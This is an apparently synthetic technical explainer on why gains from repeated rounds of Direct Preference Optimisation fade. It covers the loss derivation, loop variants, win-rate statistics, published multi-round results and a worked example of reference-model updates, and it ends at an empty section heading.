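# Why gains from Direct Preference Optimisation fade over repeated rounds

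## What happens in a round of DPO, and the ways of repeating it

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one labelled better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In classic RLHF, developers collect comparisons, train a separate reward model to score responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO merges the last two stages into a single loss that ordinary supervised training can minimise.

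Developers often run DPO more than once. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes modern practice as many rounds of feedback and optimisation, with DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers inside the loop. Open models such as Olmo 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, both from November 2025, still used DPO, although Lambert thinks it can produce a good model but not the best one. When a team repeats DPO, the first two or three rounds usually bring most of the improvement, and later rounds add little or do harm. The proposed explanations all refer to particular terms in the DPO loss or steps of the loop, so this section describes both in some detail.

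### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt, one chosen (y_c) and one rejected (y_r). The *judge* is whatever labels them as chosen or rejected. It can be a person, a reward model, another language model, the policy itself, or a program that checks answers.

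To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

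Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the first and second responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, to 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

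### From reward to loss

The derivation starts from the goal that RLHF already had, a high reward without too large a departure from a *reference model* π_ref. This is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy as it stood before training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy π, and it is zero only when the policy and the reference model are identical. The setting β controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

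Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one expectation. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log h(x,y)\big], \qquad h(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and h. The obstacle is that h does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it a proper distribution and leaves behind a term, log Z(x), that the policy cannot affect. The minimum therefore lies where the policy equals that distribution:

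$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. If the reference model writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the better response's share of the pair rises from 50 to 73 per cent at β = 1, and to 88 per cent at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A response with almost no probability under the reference model needs an enormous reward to gain a noticeable probability.

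Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels gives the DPO loss:

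$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside σ is an *implicit reward*, and their difference is the *margin*, m. The loss on one pair is −log σ(m).

The algebra is exact, but it describes an ideal optimum over all responses, while training uses only the pairs in the dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, it can improve even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

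### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of log σ(m) is σ(−m), and the frozen reference model contributes nothing to the gradient, which leaves:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term on the right raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) sets each pair's weight in the gradient. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.018 at a margin of 4. A pair that the policy orders wrongly, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88. The gradient therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong or barely gets right.

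A margin of 2 is fairly easy to reach. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 20. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes add up. If each response has 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the log-probability of each token by 0.05 in one response and lower it by 0.05 in the other.

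The weight never reaches zero. If several people labelled the same pair and split three to one, the best-fitting margin would be log 3, about 1.1, and training would settle there. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO as one of a family of losses that apply different convex functions to the margin. Another member, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), appears in several experiments on repeated training. It uses (m − 1)², so training raises margins below 1 and lowers those above it.

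The margin is measured relative to the reference model, so starting a new round with the newly trained policy as the reference resets every margin to 0 and every weight to 0.5, even for pairs the policy had already learned.

### One round, then the next

Rafailov and colleagues described a single round in the original DPO paper: sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, have people label which they prefer, and train the model to minimise the DPO loss. They expected practitioners to usually reuse public preference datasets instead. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed repeating the cycle with new responses and called this Iterative DPO.

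1. **Sample responses.** The current policy writes several responses, say K of them, to each prompt.
2. **Label them.** The judge scores or compares the K responses.
3. **Form pairs.** The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A prompt on which all K responses score the same yields no pair.
4. **Train.** The policy takes gradient steps on the DPO loss over these pairs, with the reference model frozen.
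5. **Update the reference model.** The trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round, and the cycle returns to step 1, often with new prompts.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe a standard form of repeated DPO in which the developer fits the judge once, before the first round, and each round uses its own share of the prompts. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features found inside neural networks, is a simple two-round example. The supervised starting model writes the responses and serves as the reference model in the first round, and the model trained in that round does both in the second.

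Step 5 has the most variants. Lanchantin and colleagues either keep the reference model fixed or update it together with the model that writes the responses. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes one set-up where the policy continues from the previous cycle and another where it restarts from the initial model each time. In both, the reference model is the model the policy starts from. In the runs with their own Pairwise Cringe Loss, Xu and colleagues restart from the supervised model and train on old and new pairs together. They also count training on the original human pairs as iteration 1, so their "two iterations" contain only one batch of fresh responses, and round counts from different papers may not be comparable.

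*TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that updating the reference model changes the objective. According to the closed-form solution, two perfect rounds with the same reward r and the same β would reweight the original model by e^(2r/β), which is what a single round would do with β halved.

### On-policy and off-policy, online and offline

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines two distinctions that researchers often blur. Data are *on-policy* if the current policy generated both responses, and *off-policy* if anything else did, including an earlier version of the same policy. Learning is *online* if the current policy generates the responses and the judge labels them during training, and *offline* if it uses a fixed set of responses and labels collected beforehand. Online learning usually uses on-policy data, and offline learning usually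 uses off-policy data, but a run that mixes fresh pairs with old ones is online and partly off-policy.

Lanchantin and colleagues place the choices on one scale, the *refresh interval* s, which is the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO has s = ∞ and online DPO has s = 1. Iterative DPO lies between them, typically with one update per pass through the round's data. The loss can stay the same across this scale. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss and hyperparameters for its online and offline runs and varies only the source of the responses.

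### Four loops that share a name

"More rounds of DPO" can mean any of four procedures, and a result about one may not carry over to another.

| Loop | Responses | Labels | Strictly on-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Collected once | Collected once | No |
| Fixed judge | New each round | New each round, from an unchanged judge | Only at the first step of a round |
| Retrained judge | New each round | New each round, from a judge refitted to new evidence | Only at the first step of a round |
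| Every-step regeneration | New at every step | New at every step | Yes |

In the fixed-dataset loop, each round trains the policy on the same preference pairs, so any further gain has to come from fitting them more closely or from resetting the reference model.

Most papers use "iterative DPO" to mean the fixed-judge loop, in which the same judge labels new responses each round. Zhang and colleagues question where this loop's advantage over offline DPO comes from. If the judge learned from the same pairs that offline DPO would use, its labels cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs did. Any advantage must then come from how the loop uses that information, for instance by applying it to responses that the current policy writes. A judge that learned from a larger outside collection can provide more information. Guo and colleagues add that a reward model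 trained on one model's responses has to score those of a policy that has since changed, a difficulty that grows with the number of rounds.

Retraining the judge addresses that difficulty but requires new evidence in every round. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) is a clear example, though it uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, instead of DPO. Each round deploys the current policy, records its conversations, refits a model that estimates the value of a response, and improves the policy against that estimate. The policy determines which responses receive labels, and those labels determine how the policy changes next. *SAIL* (2024) treats this mutual dependence as the key part of online RLHF.

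Self-rewarding loops look similar, but their judge can change every round without any outside evidence. In the version that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, so the judge changes only because the policy does.

Guo and colleagues generate new responses at every training step. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a separate language model chooses between them, and the policy takes a gradient step before writing the next pair. The choice of judge is separate from how often responses are regenerated. Guo and colleagues keep the same judge throughout, so the policy can still learn the judge's mistakes.

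### Why a fresh round goes stale

Under the strict definition, a round of iterative DPO is on-policy only for its first update. If a round has 6,400 pairs and each update uses 64, there are 100 updates. The first uses responses from the policy being updated. By the hundredth, the responses come from a policy 99 updates old. Many authors use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean that each round trains on fresh responses. Guo and colleagues themselves list iterative DPO as on-policy when they compare methods, and *SAEExplainer* applies the term to its second-round pairs.

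Guo and colleagues separate two sources of this mismatch: an initial gap, present if another model wrote the data, and a gradual gap, or *drift*, that opens as the policy moves away from its starting point. Sampling new responses from the current policy removes the initial gap at the start of every round. Drift still recurs in each round, and retraining the judge between rounds does not prevent it. Drift matters because, as *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains, the policy learns from one distribution of responses but has to generate from its own when used. If training shifts probability onto a new kind of answer halfway through a round, no pair in that round can correct it.

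### Which part runs out, and when?

Gains could fade because of a failure at any of the five steps. The policy's responses to a prompt may become so alike that the best and worst hardly differ. The judge may become less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. The weights on a round's pairs may shrink until further training steps change little, or the pairs may go stale before training on them ends. *TPMM-DPO* identifies the reference model as another weak point, because noisy labels can bias one round's policy and the reference model carries that bias into the next round's objective. A pair can go stale within a single round, whereas an inherited bias needs at least two rounds to develop.

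## Measuring what each round adds

A developer has to establish that the gains faded before searching for the step that failed. Successive rounds often differ by two or three points, which is within the noise of common benchmarks. A score can also rise because responses have grown longer or because the policy has learned the judge's biases.

### What to compare with what

Developers usually measure chat models by their win rate against a fixed opponent. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, which *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes as representative of everyday use. A GPT-4 model compares the policy's answer to each instruction with one that GPT-4-Turbo wrote in advance. The GPT-4 model is the *evaluator*, the term for whatever scores the finished policy, as distinct from the judge used in training. Scores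 from different rounds can be compared because the prompts and the opponent stay the same, provided that the developer also keeps the sampling settings constant.

A direct comparison with the previous round is more sensitive. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare successive versions of a policy on 256 prompts, showing it each pair in both orders and counting a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. After the second DPO round, the policy won 47.7 per cent of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 12.5 per cent, a lead of about eight standard errors. On AlpacaEval, the same round raised the win rate from 15.38 to 20.44 per cent, less than three standard errors, despite three times as many prompts. But preferences can be circular, so a policy can beat each predecessor without improving overall, and both comparisons are worth running. *Self-Play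 Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced SPPO, gives circular preferences as its reason for not using the Bradley-Terry model.

Both measures are also higher for long answers if the evaluator prefers them. In the runs by Yuan and colleagues, the average response grew from 1,092 characters before DPO to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two, and they acknowledge that this may have contributed to the result. The *length-controlled win rate* corrects for length by using a regression to predict the evaluator's preference if the two responses were equally long. This correction can reverse a conclusion. When *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* ran IPO in rounds as a baseline, the second round raised the raw win rate from 20.77 to 23.38 per cent but lowered the length-controlled one from 23.78 to 21.08, while the average length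 grew from 1,693 to 2,660. A useful report gives the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length for every round. *S-SPPO* (2026), a follow-up, reports the same three numbers.

The evaluator should also be a different model from the judge. In the SPPO experiments, PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labels the pairs and is also used to choose training settings, but the published win rates come from GPT-4-Turbo. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reconstruct a text from another language model's internal activations, and uses the same Qwen3-32B model for most of the training reward and for the main test scores. Its additional checks show why a separate evaluator matters. When training rewarded only the recovery of a text's gist, one round raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.363, but a score based on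 a simple count of matching names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.201. On clinical notes unlike the training texts, reconstructions gave the patient's sex correctly in 96 per cent of cases before DPO but in 70 per cent after four rounds, the same score as a question-answering model given no text to read.

One more control separates the effect of a new round from the effect of more training data. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics, pairing solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that did not. Their loss is the DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen solution. One round brought accuracy on the GSM8K test to 73.1 per cent, and a second round brought it to 78.0 per cent. Doubling the pairs in the first round, with no second round, gave 74.8 per cent. So about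 3 of the 5 points gained in the second round seem to come from updating the policy before sampling again.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose that a policy wins a fraction p of n comparisons. The standard error of the win rate, which measures how much it would vary with another draw of prompts, is largest when p is one half:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{805}}\approx 0.018$$

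That is a standard error of 1.76 percentage points. If two win rates have independent errors of this size, the standard error of their difference is √2 × 1.76, or 2.5 points. The difference must then be at least 1.96 times as large, or 4.9 points, to pass the usual 95 per cent test. At win rates near 25 per cent, where many published results lie, the threshold is 4.2 points. This calculation treats each comparison as a plain win or loss. The errors are somewhat smaller when the evaluator returns probabilities, and the formula is only a guide for length-controlled win rates.

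Many of the differences that papers discuss are smaller than this. In the SPPO run on Mistral-7B, the second and third rounds raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.1 and 1.6 points. In the same paper's iterative DPO baseline, the third round lowered it by 1.9 points. Each of these changes is too small to pass the test on its own.

A paired comparison does better with the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both rounds and others are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels when one compares the outcomes prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts on which the old round lost and the new one won, and c the number on which the reverse happened. The difference in win rate is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of:

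$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 90 of the 805 prompts turn from losses into wins and 60 from wins into losses, the win rate rises by 3.7 points. The paired standard error is 1.5 points, so the rise is 2.5 standard errors and passes the test. The same rise would fail an unpaired test, because the unpaired standard error is 2.5 points when win rates are near 50 per cent. The paired test needs the result for each prompt, so a developer should store these results for every round. Readers of a published table have only the totals, so they must use the stricter unpaired threshold and will miss some real differences.

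Both calculations cover only the choice of prompts. Training is random too, because the policy samples its responses and the pairs arrive in a random order, and adding test prompts doesn't remove that variation. The remedy is to repeat the training with several random seeds. Each repeat should cover the whole sequence of rounds, because a lucky first round also benefits the second. The estimated gain is the difference between two rounds within each run, averaged across runs. Three runs are better than one but still give an imprecise estimate. If the third round adds 3, 1 and −1 points in three runs, the average is 1 and the 95 per cent interval is about −4 to 6. The tables by round in Pang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues and the SPPO paper give a single figure per round, with no spread across training runs.

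### The published record

Three other papers report results over several rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) present DICE, a method that labels the next round's pairs using the policy's own implicit reward minus a length penalty. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) train a small model to rewrite proofs in the proof-checking language Lean to make them shorter, more modular or less dependent on named lemmas.

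The first number in each sequence in the table is the score before the rounds began. SPPO is related to DPO but replaces its loss with a squared error that pulls the log-ratio of each response towards a target. The rows marked DPO and IPO are baselines from the same paper.

| Work | Policy and training data | Judge | Metric | Start, then each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat; about 7,500 GSM8K problems | Answer checker | GSM8K accuracy, % | 55.6 → 73.1 → 78.0 → 81.1 → 81.6 |
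| | Same model; ARC science questions | Answer checker | ARC-Challenge accuracy, % | 77.8 → 84.8 → 86.2 → 86.7 |
| | Same model; MATH competition problems | Answer checker | MATH accuracy, % | 12.5 → 17.7 → 19.9 → 20.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B after supervised training; newly generated prompts | The policy itself | AlpacaEval 2.0 raw win rate, % | 9.94 → 15.38 → 20.44 |
| *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* | SPPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct; 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts a round | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rate, % | 17.11 → 24.79 → 26.89 → 28.53 |
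| | SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; same prompts | PairRM | Same | 22.92 → 31.73 → 35.15 → 38.77 |
| | DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct; same prompts | PairRM | Same | 17.11 → 23.81 → 24.23 → 22.30 |
| | IPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct; same prompts | PairRM | Same | 17.11 → 23.78 → 21.08 → 20.06 |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO; UltraFeedback | The policy's implicit reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rate | Headline gains of 8.0 and 9.4 points; a fall in round 3 |
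| Tu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B; MATH problems | Reward model, retrained each round | Mean of four mathematics tests, % | 56.7 → 62.7 → 64.0 → 65.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; 8,000 MATH problems | Answer checker | Mean of five mathematics tests, % | 32.0, nearly level by round 3, 48.2 after round 6 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; Lean proofs | Lean and a proof metric | Mean reduction in proof steps, best of 16 attempts | 0.236 → 0.265 → 0.318 → 0.330 → 0.299 |
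| | Same | Same | Mean gain in modularity | 0.007 → 0.062 → 0.134 → 0.143 → 0.096 |
| | Same | Same | Mean reduction in named lemmas | 0.056 → 0.137 → 0.206 → 0.165 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B reading Llama-3.1-8B activations; texts of six kinds | Qwen3-32B, plus matching names and numbers | Share of information recovered | 0.389 → 0.472 after round 1, 0.624 after round 4 |

The papers' round counts are not exactly comparable. Yuan and colleagues call the supervised model iteration 1, so their three iterations include two rounds of DPO. Chen and colleagues start from models already trained with one round of DPO on human preferences, so their third round is the fourth in total.

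### Slower gain, plateau and decline

Scores over repeated rounds follow three patterns. In a slower gain, each later round raises the score by less than the first did. In a plateau, further rounds leave the score unchanged, and in a decline they lower it. A run can go through all three, and different measures of the same run can follow different patterns.

Gains slow and then level off most clearly in mathematics with an answer checker. On GSM8K, the four rounds run by Pang and colleagues added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The last gain is about seven more correct answers out of 1,319 and could easily be due to chance. The third round on ARC-Challenge also added half a point, or six questions out of 1,172. Results on MATH are less noisy because it has 5,000 test problems, but the third round's gain of 0.9 points is still below the threshold. Pang and colleagues interpret the shrinking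 gains as a sign of an upper limit, especially because every round reused the same prompts.

The first run by Tu and colleagues seems to be an exception, since its third round added 1.8 points after only 1.3 in the second. Most of the third-round gain came from Minerva Math, where the score rose from 28.7 to 34.2 per cent, or 15 more of the test's 272 problems solved. In the same round, GSM8K rose by 0.6 points and a set of Chinese college-entrance questions fell by 0.8. I would not conclude from this that the gains were accelerating.

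In the same run, Tu and colleagues scored both single answers, generated by taking the most probable token at each step, and majority votes over 64 sampled answers. Between the first and third rounds, the single-answer average rose by 3.1 points, while the majority-vote average rose by only 1.1, from 69.2 to 70.3. Part of the later gain may therefore come from the policy giving on its first attempt the answer it already reached most often.

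In chat training, how gains change over rounds depends on the measure. SPPO shows a slower gain on both models. From the first round to the third, the length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points for the Llama-3 policy, which exceeds the noise, and by 3.7 points for the Mistral policy, which is within it. For the iterative DPO baseline, the third-round fall on AlpacaEval is within the noise, but the same policy's GSM8K accuracy dropped from 39.95 to 32.30 per cent, about four standard errors. The chat pairs were not meant to teach or preserve arithmetic. In the runs by Yuan and colleagues, two rounds of DPO doubled the AlpacaEval win rate but led to smaller drops in accuracy, from 60.27 to 57.70 per cent on GSM8K and from 57.51 to 53.13 per cent on ARC-Challenge.

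In DICE, the length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark fell in the third round. It also fell in a baseline where the policy labelled its own responses by answering a grading prompt. *TPMM-DPO* reports a decline in later rounds too.

In proof rewriting, scores on all three metrics eventually fell. The score for named lemmas peaked in the second round and fell by a fifth in the third, while the other two peaked in the third round and fell in the fourth. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to saturation, in which the policy has already learned the common, high-yield rewrites, so later rounds offer fewer new ones and more narrow or noisy examples. But the share of theorems whose proofs became shorter stayed between 12 and 13 per cent through all four rounds, so the rise and fall in the average reflects how much the policy shortened a small group of proofs. For named lemmas, the share of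 theorems with a rewrite that Lean accepted fell from 75 per cent before training to 37 per cent after the third round, as the policy attempted bolder changes and more of them failed.

In the activation study, Zhao and colleagues ran up to six rounds of DPO and found large improvements in the first few and smaller ones afterwards. The reconstructions also became repetitive. Before DPO, repeated four-word sequences made up at least half of the text in 1.5 per cent of outputs. That share rose to 10.8 per cent after one round and 36.6 per cent after four. The average output also grew from 29 words to 48. Because the recovery score was still improving, a developer who tracked only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

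### Ceilings, selected checkpoints and short runs

A win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so equal improvements in a policy raise it by less and less as it nears that limit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy whose reward advantage over a fixed opponent grows from 1.5 to 2, 2.5 and 3 has win rates of 82, 88, 92 and 95 per cent. Converting each win rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes this effect, and using a stronger opponent avoids it.

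Converting to log-odds also works for low scores, where it can reveal a slowdown that doesn't show in percentage points. The two DPO rounds of Yuan and colleagues added 5.4 and 5.1 points, but in log-odds they added 0.50 and 0.35. For accuracy scores, a simple alternative is the share of remaining errors that each round removes. On GSM8K, the four rounds of Pang and colleagues removed 39, 18, 14 and 3 per cent of the remaining errors, so the fading is not just an effect of the scale.

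Reporting only the best checkpoint overstates its score and hides how scores changed between rounds. If four rounds are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.76 points, the highest of the four will on average be 1.8 points too high. The next round will then probably score lower even if it is just as good. Choosing the round on validation prompts and scoring it on separate test prompts removes this bias, and Zhao and colleagues choose theirs on validation data. The other rounds still belong in the report, because a reader who sees only the start and the selected round cannot tell a steady rise from an early jump.

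Changing the settings during a run also makes it harder to measure what each round adds. Tu and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7 for three rounds, then raised it to 1.0 and finally 1.2, because performance had nearly converged and they wanted more varied responses. (A higher temperature makes the policy choose less probable tokens more often.) Their final score of 48.2 per cent therefore doesn't show what six rounds with the same settings would have achieved, and without such a run for comparison, the later improvement can't be attributed to the higher temperature either. Pang and colleagues also raised the temperature, from 0.8 to 1.3, for the third and fourth rounds on GSM8K, hoping to get enough wrong answers to form pairs. The 48.2 per cent score is also a coarse measure because it gives equal weight to five tests, one of which, AIME24, has only 30 problems. One more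 correct solution there raises the average by 0.7 points.

Many runs end too early to show a plateau or a decline. The SPPO experiments stopped after three rounds, as did those in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) and *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Yuan and colleagues list their three iterations in a single setting as a limitation and expect the improvement to saturate in practice. Ahuja and colleagues' scores for proof length rose from 0.265 to 0.318 to 0.330 over three rounds, then fell to 0.299. Had they stopped after three rounds, they would have seen only a slowing gain. To find out whether scores will keep rising, level off or fall, a developer needs to continue for at least a round or two beyond the apparent peak, with the settings unchanged.

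## Training again on the same preference dataset

When every round uses the same preference pairs, later rounds can change only how far the policy moves in response to the same labels. That distance depends mainly on whether the developer keeps the original reference model or replaces it after each round.

### More epochs with a fixed reference model

With a fixed reference model, the loss is the same function in every round, so a second round is just another pass through the data. If people split three to one on a pair, its margin stays at the best-fitting value, log 3. If a pair has only one label, its margin m keeps growing, but ever more slowly as the pair's weight, σ(−m), shrinks.

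A simple model gives an idea of how slowly. Suppose that each training step raises a pair's margin in proportion to its weight, so that dm/dt = c/(1 + e^m) for some constant c. Starting from a margin of zero, the solution is:

$$m + e^{m} = 1 + ct$$

Reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4 units of training (ct = 8.4), a margin of 4 takes 58 and a margin of 6 takes 408. The policy already orders the pair correctly at a margin of 2. Reaching a margin of 6 takes 49 times as much training and does not change that order, but raises the implied chance that the chosen response is better from 88 to 99.8 per cent.

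Because pairs share the policy's parameters, an extra epoch can still teach the policy some pairs it had not yet learned, but that benefit also shrinks quickly. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trained a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model with DPO and found that its accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses improved much more slowly after the second epoch. They take this as a sign of overfitting.

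### Replacing the reference model divides β by the number of rounds

Now suppose that the developer makes the trained policy the new reference model after each round. Let π₀ be the initial model and r̂ the estimated reward, meaning the reward that best fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. If training reaches the ideal optimum, two such rounds are equivalent to one with β halved, and the same reasoning covers any number. Every round has the same pairs and labels, so the best-fitting reward is always r̂, and each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r̂/β), up to normalisation. After k rounds:

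$$\pi_k(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A single round with β/k in place of β has exactly this solution, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also derives. Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, and the extra rounds move the policy further from the starting model without adding information.

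With the three-to-one split, the first round fits a margin of log 3. The second round fits log 3 again, relative to the new reference model, so the total margin relative to the initial model is log 9. That would be the right fit if the labels had split nine to one. After a third round, the policy fits a split of 27 to one, even though the labels still split three to one.

In practice, rounds stop before the optimum. Replacing the reference model then also removes the slowdown described above, because every margin restarts at zero. In the simple model, three rounds that each add a margin of 2 reach a total of 6 with three times as much training as the first round. Reaching 6 with a fixed reference model takes 49 times as much training as the first round.

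More movement can help. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* notes that a large β limits the best policy to lower rewards, so if the developer set β too high, a second round can correct the mistake. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that M-DPO, a method for multi-step mathematics, worked better with an updated reference model than with a fixed one, although M-DPO also collects new responses between rounds. On a fixed dataset, repeated rounds amount to trying smaller and smaller values of β, which a developer can do directly.

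### A worked example

Take one prompt with three possible responses. The initial model writes them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The estimated rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so the estimate is right about the two common responses and badly wrong about the rare one. Such an error is plausible. If the initial model wrote the pairs, the third response would appear in only about 2 per cent of them, and a few mistaken labels could decide its estimated reward. With β = 1, the formula gives:

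| Round | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Mean estimated reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.28 | −0.02 |

In the first round, Response 1 loses 25 points of probability. Response 2 gains 22 of them and Response 3 only 3, so the policy mostly shifts probability from a mediocre response to a better one. But every round multiplies the odds of Response 3 against Response 2 by e, about 2.7. In the third round, Response 1 has little probability left to lose, and about half of the 19 points that Response 3 gains come from Response 2, the best of the three. The mean estimated reward rises by about 0.29 every round, so a developer who tracked only that number would see steady progress.

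Treating k as a continuous quantity gives a general condition for the turning point:

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_k}(r,\hat r)$$

The mean true reward rises as long as the true and estimated rewards have a positive covariance across the responses the policy currently writes. In the example, the covariance is 0.20 at the start, 0.07 after one round and −0.27 after two. It crosses zero at about k = 1.25, where the mean true reward peaks at 0.54. One round at β = 0.8 would reach that peak. If the estimate were perfect, the covariance would equal the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so extra rounds could not lower the mean reward. Their gains would still shrink as the policy concentrated on the best response.

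With a fixed reference model at β = 1, the ideal policy would stay at 0.53 however many epochs the developer ran. With β = 3 and a new reference model each round, it would reach 0.53 after three rounds and could still decline after that.

### Responses that the pairs do not constrain

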